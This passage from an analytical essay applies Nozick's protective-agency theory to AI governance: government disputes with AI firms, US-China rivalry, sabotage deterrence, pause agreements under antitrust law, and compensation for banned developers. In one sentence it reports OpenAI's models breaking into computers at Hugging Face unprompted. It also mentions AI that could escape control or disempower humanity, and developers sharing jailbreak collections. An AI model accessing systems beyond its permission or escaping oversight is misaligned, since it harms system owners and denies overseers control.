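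In the meantime, anyone who knows the weaknesses may have an advantage over those who have not switched. The agency warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to read later. The US government could do the same to other countries, and it knows something about the weaknesses that most of them do not. Nobody has reported that it is using the findings this way, but other governments have no good way to check. A disclosure to one state can therefore both protect the public and strengthen that state against others.

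This advantage may not last long. Two companies made such discoveries separately within months of each other, and their statement notes that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. It also quotes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Gambetta's mafiosi profited when their customers stayed afraid, and sellers of computer security have a similar interest. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that cybersecurity shares soared and bitcoin plunged during the week of warnings. But the two AI companies and the government coordinated their statements to calm people.

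### When a protector refuses the state's terms

Unlike Nozick's agencies, technology firms compete under states that can regulate them, take them to court or stop buying from them. A dispute over military use of a firm's technology showed how far one state would go in using such powers.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. When Anthropic would not drop its restrictions, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The government also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors they could not do even unrelated business with it. OpenAI had meanwhile announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, so the military still had access to AI.

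On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin struck down these measures in California. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling let the Pentagon buy another product if it decided that Anthropic's restrictions made Claude the wrong one. The ruling barred the Pentagon from using powers outside the contract to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticising its position in public.

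The administration was divided over the blacklist. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported in early September that the Pentagon was standing by it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain risk label, with one judge dissenting. Anthropic was then weighing its options, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

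Anthropic kept its restrictions but lost its military business, and the Pentagon got rid of a supplier it disliked without getting the terms it wanted. A dominant agency in Nozick's sense would have had little to fear from an angry client. But the Pentagon, as Anthropic's client, could threaten the company's business with other customers, and the only obstacle was the US government's own courts.

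The government still needed the company. Four days after the appeals ruling, Anthropic signed the White House Accord along with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the accord's safety commitments as voluntary, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists independent audits and stronger internal controls among them. Although the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, by December officials were consulting the company about the cryptography that protects the country.

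### Sovereigns or contractors?

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in "The Technopolar Moment" (2021) that the largest technology companies had become a kind of sovereign. He wrote that they set the rules in a digital world that governments only partly control, and that people and states depend on them for services they cannot easily replace. Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, replied in "Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order" (2021) that states would remain in charge because they still control territory and armed force and can regulate the companies.

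*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, takes a position closer to Bremmer's. It argues that AI is moving economic and increasingly political power from governments to companies. Universities began much of the research behind today's models, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that one index tracked. The essay compares today's technology companies with the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of world trade and had its own army. It says today's companies may have less economic and military power than the East India Company did, but arguably have more cultural and political influence.

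The comparison also supports Walt's argument. Parliament began to regulate the East India Company closely in the 1770s, and in 1858 the British state took over its army and its rule in India. Even a company with its own soldiers was a contractor that the state could dismiss, although doing so took most of a century and a huge rebellion.

In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, the legal scholar Cohen starts from Nozick and is suspicious of both readings. She repeats an old criticism that libertarians worry about the state and overlook private power, which can grow out of the cooperation Nozick wanted to protect. But she thinks the richest technology owners want to keep the state and try to reshape it to suit themselves, because they depend on a strong and wealthy state for their own enrichment. If she is right, a firm can strengthen the state as its contractor while gaining influence over it.

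In the United States, the contractor reading better describes the use of force, since no AI developer has an army and the government could shut one out of military work within months. Bremmer's reading is better at explaining the government's dependence on these companies. An official who cannot replace a company's model or satellites has to listen to the people who run the company, but this gives them far less power than a monopoly on force would.

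The difference between a sovereign and a contractor is harder to see from abroad. Ukraine cannot regulate SpaceX as the US government can, and Ukrainians cannot vote in American elections. When a Ukrainian pilot's drone loses its signal, the effect on him is the same whether SpaceX or the US government ordered the limit. His government needs to know which one did, because the company might accept money or a promise about how Ukraine will use the service, while the White House might want Ukraine to stop bombing refineries.

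## Territorial division and federation among AI powers

The US government can overrule an American AI developer, but it has no authority over a Chinese one. No higher court can enforce its rulings on the two states, so they resemble Nozick's protective agencies more closely than two American companies do. In Nozick's account, if neither the United States nor China wins outright, they could either divide the world along a border or reach a standoff and agree on common rules.

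### What takes the place of distance

In Boulding's model, a weaker power can survive because its rival's strength declines with distance. Distance hardly weakens software. A model running in California works almost as well for a user in Jakarta as for one in San Francisco, and a hacker can attack from another continent.

But the software runs on machines in particular places. A data centre needs land, electricity and permits, and the local government can cut off its power or send in the police. An AI power therefore probably loses most of its strength abruptly at a border, rather than gradually with distance.

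Suppose country A has a strength of 100 and country B has 60, and A loses 50 whenever it acts inside B's territory. A then has only 50 there, and B survives. B is safe as long as this loss is larger than A's lead, however close together the two countries are. But if A's strength passes 110, A is stronger everywhere in B's territory at once. The border might therefore not move at all until it collapses, whereas in Boulding's model a growing lead moves the border gradually, which gives the weaker side some warning.

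### The American and Chinese blocs

Neither country makes everything it needs. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC has a near monopoly on advanced chips, and that the Dutch company ASML has almost complete control of a type of machine needed to make them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and ASML does not sell its most advanced machines there either. These controls can change quickly. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

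Both governments also promote their own industries. The American AI Exports Program helps American firms win contracts abroad, though an article listed in ProMarket's *Antitrust and Competition* warns that the program could stifle smaller American competitors. China's 2025 "AI Plus" plan aims to spread AI through most of the country's economy, and Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download.

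Software crosses borders easily, which also helps the weaker side, because copying lets it learn from the leader's models without having the leader's chips. In an April 2026 memo, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that foreign groups, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. He wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group that quotes the memo in comments to the antitrust agencies.

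Most other countries do not yet fall clearly within one AI power's territory. A Brazilian company can rent an American model for one job and download a Chinese one for another. Unlike Nozick's clients, a company that uses a model to sort invoices does not need a supplier that can win fights nearby. An army buying drones or network defence has much more reason to commit to one side.

The division looks fairly stable now, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders. It would become much less stable if AI began to accelerate AI research faster than rivals could copy the results, or if one side's models could reliably disable the other's power grid or army from abroad. Crossing a border would barely weaken such an attack, so a smaller lead would be enough to win.

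### Threatening to sabotage a winner

A country that expects its rival to make a breakthrough in AI might act first to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which no state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

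The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see, while under MAIM they threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds. A state therefore has to know how close its rival is to succeeding. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal acknowledges.

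Even fairly good intelligence gathering might not be enough. Suppose 5 out of every 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and a state's spies correctly flag 80% of those but also flag 10% of the harmless projects. For every 100 projects, they would flag 4 real bids and 9 or 10 harmless projects. If the state attacked every project they flagged, it would hit a harmless one about 70% of the time and still miss one real bid in five.

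Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. They argue that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the sensible course is to make the threats more stable. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks states could refuse to take part in deterrence, but it does not make AI projects easier to observe. The obvious remedy is to let foreign inspectors in, and two rivals that agree to this have moved some way from a standoff towards Nozick's common court.

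*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising because it slows both sides' progress, whereas racing speeds it up. However, it doubts that threats could stop progress permanently and warns that they could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining way to threaten them.

An example with invented numbers shows why that would be dangerous. Suppose a country would lose 100 if its rival's project succeeded, and could certainly stop the project by attacking. If it would lose 10 from retaliation for a cyberattack and 70 from retaliation for a missile strike, a cyberattack is worthwhile once the project's chance of success exceeds 10%, but a missile strike only once it exceeds 70%. The better each side protects its data centres from hackers, the longer its rival waits and the more violent any attack will be.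 Waiting also makes the rival more likely to find out too late to stop the project.

### One project or common rules

The rivals could instead merge their projects. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, the only body in the world that would be allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would have no one left to race, but they would have to agree on who controlled the results, the same difficulty that makes grand coalitions hard to form in the models of conflict.

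OpenAI's charter contains a smaller version of the idea. OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. This is like a weaker protective agency volunteering to join the winner. But Felstead points out that the charter gives no measurable criteria for such a project, so OpenAI could always decide that the leader did not qualify.

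AI projects that adopted common rules would remain separate. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) describes a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which testers check new models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once the danger has been dealt with. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a credible pause would need the participation of developers in several countries, and rules for what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

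A pause is more like a price cartel than like arbitration, since each developer gains by secretly continuing while the others stop. It may be even harder to sustain than a cartel, whose members can expect to earn less once they are caught cheating. Suppose pausing would earn a developer 100 a year, but a year of secret work would give it a lead worth 110 a year even after it was caught. The developer would then do better by cheating, however much it valued the future. Inspectors would have to catch it before it gained the lead, because later punishment would be too weak.

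In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked developers to pause for six months, and none did. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that in 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for a slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists obstacles to a slowdown, including competition with China, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump.

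### Sharing warnings and shutting rivals out

Developers already cooperate on less demanding things. In 2023 they founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole 2026). In March 2025 it announced that all its members had agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and information about abilities that could help someone build weapons or launch cyberattacks. They plan to try sharing with outsiders, starting with other frontier developers.

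A Forum member loses little by telling the others about a jailbreak, and all members benefit if fewer models are easy to misuse. The Forum therefore needs much less enforcement than a pause would. But members could also use the channel they created for sharing warnings to coordinate against a competitor.

Cooperation among AI developers against distillation could also suppress competition. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. If they share lists of suspicious accounts, they can block a company that would otherwise move from copying one developer's models to copying another's. They could also use the lists to block a cheaper competitor that had copied nothing, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference. The Chinese companies accused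 of copying also charge less, so American developers would profit from blocking them whether or not the accusations were true.

Project Glasswing, which gave chosen companies early access to Anthropic's Mythos model to repair software, raises a similar worry. Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket in 2026, warned that it could amount to a group boycott. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser before smaller browser makers could secure theirs, and the security company CrowdStrike was included while smaller rivals were not. She thought it unclear how Anthropic had chosen its partners. Anthropic had a good reason to keep the model from attackers, but that doesn't explain why one honest security firm got access and another did not. Anthropic might have had too few staff to include more firms, put the most widely used software first, or favoured some companies over others.

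Cowen's dilemma was that a network of protection agencies able to punish outlaws could also punish honest newcomers. A competition authority can take AI companies to court, a restraint his agencies did not face.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against cartels, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output, and Felstead thinks a formal agreement between AI developers to pause could easily fall into that category. A developer that pauses alone is safe because it has agreed to nothing. The risk is lower if each developer signs a separate contract with an independent auditor, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

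Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to last, but they are also the clearest proof of an agreement between competitors. Arguing that the pause is for safety may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition endangered the public. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would first have to accept the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

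Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down that would make their subscriptions worth less. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs did not object to companies slowing down individually. Publicly supporting an essay is weak evidence of a cartel, since nobody had agreed on terms or penalties. A properly enforced pause would give the plaintiffs a much better case.

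Officials were wary too. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. By October the administration was calling their request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Congress had been more sympathetic. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill.

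In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that the man proposing the slowdown ran the company that was winning. How much this matters depends on the kind of slowdown. If every developer stops all work for a year, a leader that is six months ahead stays six months ahead, and its rivals lose a year in which they might have caught up. If the rule instead sets a limit that no model may pass, the leader has to stop at the limit while the others catch up. A leader that wanted only to protect its position would prefer the first rule, so its choice between them would be some evidence of its motives.

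Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted the agencies to publish guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. In July the Department of Justice restarted its business review letters, which let a company ask about a plan before carrying it out (Morrison Foerster, *The Return of the DOJ Antitrust Division's Business Review Letters*, 2026). Such letters suit information-sharing better than a pause, because the department can specify who may join and what they may discuss. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants legal protection for safety work, but quotes a former official who would withhold it from groups that exclude outsiders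 without a technical or investment reason.

Felstead thinks the cleanest way to arrange a pause would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified danger levels, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. This would solve the problem among American companies because the government can bind them all, but no government can bind both the United States and China.

### Would the federation be the dominant agency?

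A federation of AI powers can enforce its rules only if the member that breaks them is weaker than the other members combined. Suppose four members have forces of 40, 30, 20 and 10. The other three have a combined force of 60, so they can probably make the strongest member obey. If the strongest member's force doubles to 80, they can't, and it will follow the federation's rulings only if it chooses to. The federation therefore has to stop any member from becoming stronger than the rest combined, which means controlling how fast each one develops AI.

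The United States proposed something similar for nuclear technology in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous atomic work, and no country could have used a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union refused because it would have been subject to a majority it expected to be hostile, while the Americans kept their bombs until the controls were working. A federation with a veto would have been easier to join but could not have punished the powerful countries that held the veto.

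By Nozick's definition, a federation that could bind all its members would be the dominant agency, even if it had no army and relied on theirs. It could still be much better than rule by a single victorious country, because its members would have votes and could limit its powers. They might allow it only to inspect data centres and stop the most dangerous training, and settle other disputes themselves. But if AI came to determine who wins wars, a federation that controlled who could train the best models would also control who could defend themselves, and its members would find it hard to take that power back.

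## Barring independent AI development with compensation

A government or federation that controls who may train powerful AI has to decide what it owes the people it stops. Nozick's dominant agency may stop risky enforcers if it compensates them for the disadvantages this causes. Applied to AI, this principle would allow some bans and rule out others. It would also require paying some developers, though usually much less than they would ask for.

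### Which dangers could justify a ban

Nozick did not think people had the right to stop a rival agency from growing just because it might attack them later. By the same reasoning, a government would have no right to bar a company from training a model just because the company might one day use it to seize power. It could bar the training if the danger doesn't depend on a further decision by the company, for instance if the model might break into other people's computers without anyone telling it to, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

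Releasing a model for anyone to download is harder to classify. Nozick noted that his rule would also protect someone who publishes the plans of banks' alarm systems, since any robbery depends on other people's decisions. He left open whether others could forbid this, but thought the clearest candidates for a ban were acts that could only be meant to help wrongdoers. Most developers of open-weight models have other reasons for publishing them.

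Where the danger does come from the training itself, Nozick's three kinds of outsider have fairly close counterparts:

| Developer | May a government stop it? | Does the government owe it anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Plans attacks, or knowingly runs a large risk of mass death | Yes | No |
| Has shown that its methods are about as safe as those of permitted developers | No | The question does not arise |
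| Means no harm, but uses risky or untested methods | Yes, at least until it shows they are safe | Yes, for any disadvantage |

A simple limit on computing power applies equally to developers in the last two rows. The best defence of such a limit is that no developer has yet shown that its methods are safe above it. But that defence would put every developer in the last row, so the government would have no reason to exempt its favourites.

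### Who could judge

A group of leading AI developers would probably share the dominant agency's bias against other people's procedures, and it would also profit from every refusal. It could reduce the bias by publishing its tests in advance, applying them to its own models, and having outsiders grade the results without knowing whose model produced them.

A government could do the judging instead. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley, would have the Energy Department set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, a House discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte, defines an "independent verification organization". Such a body might be neutral, but less so if the largest developers paid most of its fees. Neither arrangement would look neutral to a Chinese company, because the US government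 depends on American models.

Even a fair judge would have to consider the developers' combined risk. If ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%. Nozick denied that an agency could choose which of many equally risky people may continue, so it couldn't use this combined risk to justify allowing only one developer. If the total must stay near 1%, the fairer rule is to limit all ten, including the leader, to about 0.1% each. A government that can't get them to reduce their risks that far would have to stop them all or choose impartially, such as by lottery.

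### What a barred company loses

Suppose a small company makes software for hospitals. After its other costs, it has $24 million a year left to spend on an AI model. It planned to train its own for $20 million a year, but doing so would exceed a new compute limit. A permitted developer sells access to an equally good model for $26 million.

| | Trains its own model | Buys access at full price | Buys access at a discount |
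|---|---|---|---|
| Money available | $24 million | $24 million | $24 million |
| Cost of the model | $20 million | $26 million | $20 million |
| Profit or loss | $4 million profit | $2 million loss | $4 million profit |

The company saves the $20 million it would have spent on training, so the ban costs it $6 million a year. The epileptic's loss is calculated the same way, by subtracting what he saves by not running a car from his taxi fares. A stricter reading of Nozick would give the company only $2 million, enough to break even. If it had $60 million to spend instead of $24 million, it could comfortably pay for access itself, and the government might owe it nothing.

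The government could pay the $6 million in cash, but the money would go to the permitted developer, which could then raise its price. If it charged $32 million, the government would owe the company $12 million. Requiring the developer to sell access for $20 million would avoid this. If serving the company costs the developer $12 million, the developer still makes $8 million and taxpayers pay nothing.

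However, the discount makes the company depend on a possible competitor, which could see how it uses the model, give it worse service or cut it off. Cash would let the company choose among suppliers if there were several. Payment in kind therefore needs a long contract and someone other than the seller to enforce it.

### Lost hopes, users and poorer countries

The company may also have hoped to build a model worth $1 billion. A one-in-ten chance of success would have an expected value of $100 million, but Nozick's principle would not require compensation for losing that chance, just as it does not cover his manufacturer's lost profits from a dangerous process. The case for compensating a lost chance of power over other people is even weaker, because nobody needs such power to live a normal life.

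This seems harsh if the permitted developer goes on to make the billion itself. The better remedy is to make that developer help pay the compensation, as the agency's clients do, because the ban makes the developer safer and protects it from competitors.

The hospitals that buy the company's software may have to pay more, but the ban does not forbid them to do anything, so the principle gives them no claim of their own. Most poorer countries fall in between. A treaty might forbid them to train powerful models, but they could not have afforded to anyway. Strictly applied, the principle would therefore compensate a rich country with chips and engineers before a poor one without them. The poor country's claim would grow if training became cheap enough for it to afford, or if the ban kept the price of access high. There may be other good reasons to share AI's benefits with the poor.

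### When nobody could pay for the harm

Nozick considered three policies towards a risky act. Others can forbid it, allow it if the person pays anyone he harms, or allow it if he pays everyone he puts at risk. Paying only the victims works badly if they might die, so Nozick thought the next best policy might be to pay everyone at risk. He also imagined that people could sell the right to compensation for their own deaths while they were alive to enjoy the money.

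These arrangements fail when the risk is to all of humanity, because nobody would be left to pay or collect, and so nobody would buy the rights. Paying people in advance also becomes impossible as the risk grows. If everyone would accept $10 to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, paying 8 billion people would cost $80 billion. If the risk were one in a thousand and the price rose in proportion, it would cost $80 trillion, most of what the world produces in a year. Many people would refuse at any price, and young children cannot agree at all. A ban is therefore the only policy left for a large enough risk of mass death.

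But the government may still owe the developer compensation. Nozick thought the epileptic had a claim even though he might kill someone, so the risk of irreparable harm does not by itself cancel a developer's claim. A developer loses its claim if it knew the risk was large and went ahead anyway, because it then belongs with the outlaws. If it honestly and reasonably thought its training was safe, it has a modest claim, like the hospital software company's, to compensation for its practical disadvantage but not for the fortune it hoped to make.

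### The 2026 ban bill

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning everyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new federal agency had set safety rules. After that, firms would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

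A person who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors' summary of the bill mentions no compensation for anyone it would stop, though a short summary might leave out such a provision.

Nozick's principle might entitle companies to surprisingly little compensation under the bill. Because the ban would bind everyone, no permitted rival could overcharge the others, and most AI companies and engineers could earn a living from less advanced systems. American law has sometimes been just as strict about compensation. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer after the state's ban on alcohol cut the value of his brewery from $10,000 to $2,500. A small company that had put everything into a model the bill made illegal would still have a fair claim to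 help with changing its business.

The bill is harder to defend where it covers existing models. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits. One of these is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors have said that today's models can automate it. A developer could not escape the ban by showing that it controlled its model well. This strictness is reasonable for a system that could overpower humanity, since nobody has shown how to control one, but less reasonable for models that companies already use every day, unless the government can show that their safeguards are inadequate.

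The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposed the permanent ban but thought a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years (Marcus 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). A pause is closer to how Nozick's agency treats an unfamiliar procedure, which it may block while it investigates. A pause could also cost the government more than a ban, because the agency owes the person's full loss if the procedure proves reliable. A government that paused a developer for a year and then found its methods sound would presumably owe the developer its lost profit too.

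Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress, although some employees of leading AI companies supported it. Casar has since called for a narrower bill against AI that designs and builds better AI.

### Paying countries not to build

The sponsors also want the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use measures such as export controls to stop its development worldwide. Other countries have no vote in Congress, so they may want something in return for complying. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed that leading AI countries regulate their own developers, share the benefits of safe AI widely, and work together to keep other countries from undermining these rules.

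The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contains a similar bargain. Five countries could keep their nuclear weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The others gave up the right to acquire such weapons, accepted inspections and were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. Nearly every country has joined, so the terms were evidently acceptable to many governments. Unlike Nozick's independents, governments could refuse. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built weapons. North Korea left the treaty before testing its own.

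Compensation in kind has two problems that would also arise with AI. First, it can help recipients build what they are barred from building. India made its first nuclear explosive, tested in 1974, with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Access to an AI model that stays on the supplier's computers is safer, but the supplier can end the compensation by switching off access.

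The payment can also fail to replace the protection a country gives up. A power station, for example, provides electricity but doesn't deter an attack. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for reactor fuel, money and promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. The fuel could not protect Ukraine, though the weapons might not have either, because Moscow had controlled their launch codes.

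### Insurance instead of a ban

A government could let anyone train a powerful model if they had enough insurance to pay for the damage it might cause. Suppose a training run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $2 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 million, so an insurer might charge $3 million. A developer with better safeguards would pay less. The insurer would lose money if it misjudged those safeguards, so it would have a better reason to assess them accurately than the developer's competitors would.

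Nozick concluded that drivers who could not afford insurance should have it subsidised. Few AI developers would qualify for a similar subsidy, because a company that can't afford insurance can usually buy access to someone else's model, while a person who can't drive may be unable to get to work. But without a subsidy, compulsory insurance would favour large companies.

Insurance also fails when the damage exceeds what any insurer can pay. In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed partly solving this by charging developers extra for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose one in every hundred accidents of some kind would become a $100 billion disaster that nobody could pay for. Adding $1 billion to the damages for each smaller accident would make developers bear roughly the expected cost of the disaster. This works only if small accidents come first, so it does nothing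 about a model that behaves well until it causes a catastrophe.

### Buying a monopoly

Nozick's safeguard against paying competitors simply to get rid of them is that people will not pay more for a ban than it is worth to them. A government that bars 50 companies like the one in the example owes them $300 million a year. If the added safety is worth only $200 million a year to the public, taxpayers should refuse to pay for the ban.

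But the one permitted developer might earn an extra $1 billion a year without competitors. It would then pay the $300 million itself, even if the ban made nobody safer. Nozick's safeguard therefore fails when the people who pay also profit from the monopoly. A government could restore it by taxing away the extra profit or limiting the developer's prices, and by counting only the gain in safety when it decides whether the ban is worthwhile.

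### Losing the means of self-protection

A discount on a seller's model cannot replace a model that the buyer needed for defence against that seller. Nozick's agency protects independents against its paying clients, but not against itself. Similarly, a country that gives up AI development in return for access to an American model can hardly rely on that model in a dispute with the United States.

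This matters little to the hospital software company, which never expected its model to defend it and can go to court if someone cheats it. It also matters less if the forbidden AI would probably escape everyone's control, because an AI that is likely to destroy its owner offers poor protection. And if the ban also binds the strongest country, the others have one less threat to defend against.

The objection is much stronger when the leader forbids others to train powerful models while still training its own. A weaker country with its own AI might have been able to resist the leader, even if it could not win. To compensate for the loss of that ability, the leader would have to give weaker countries some control over what it does, such as by allowing foreign inspectors in its data centres or giving those countries a vote on how it uses its most powerful models. The leader would probably find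 this control much harder to give up than money.
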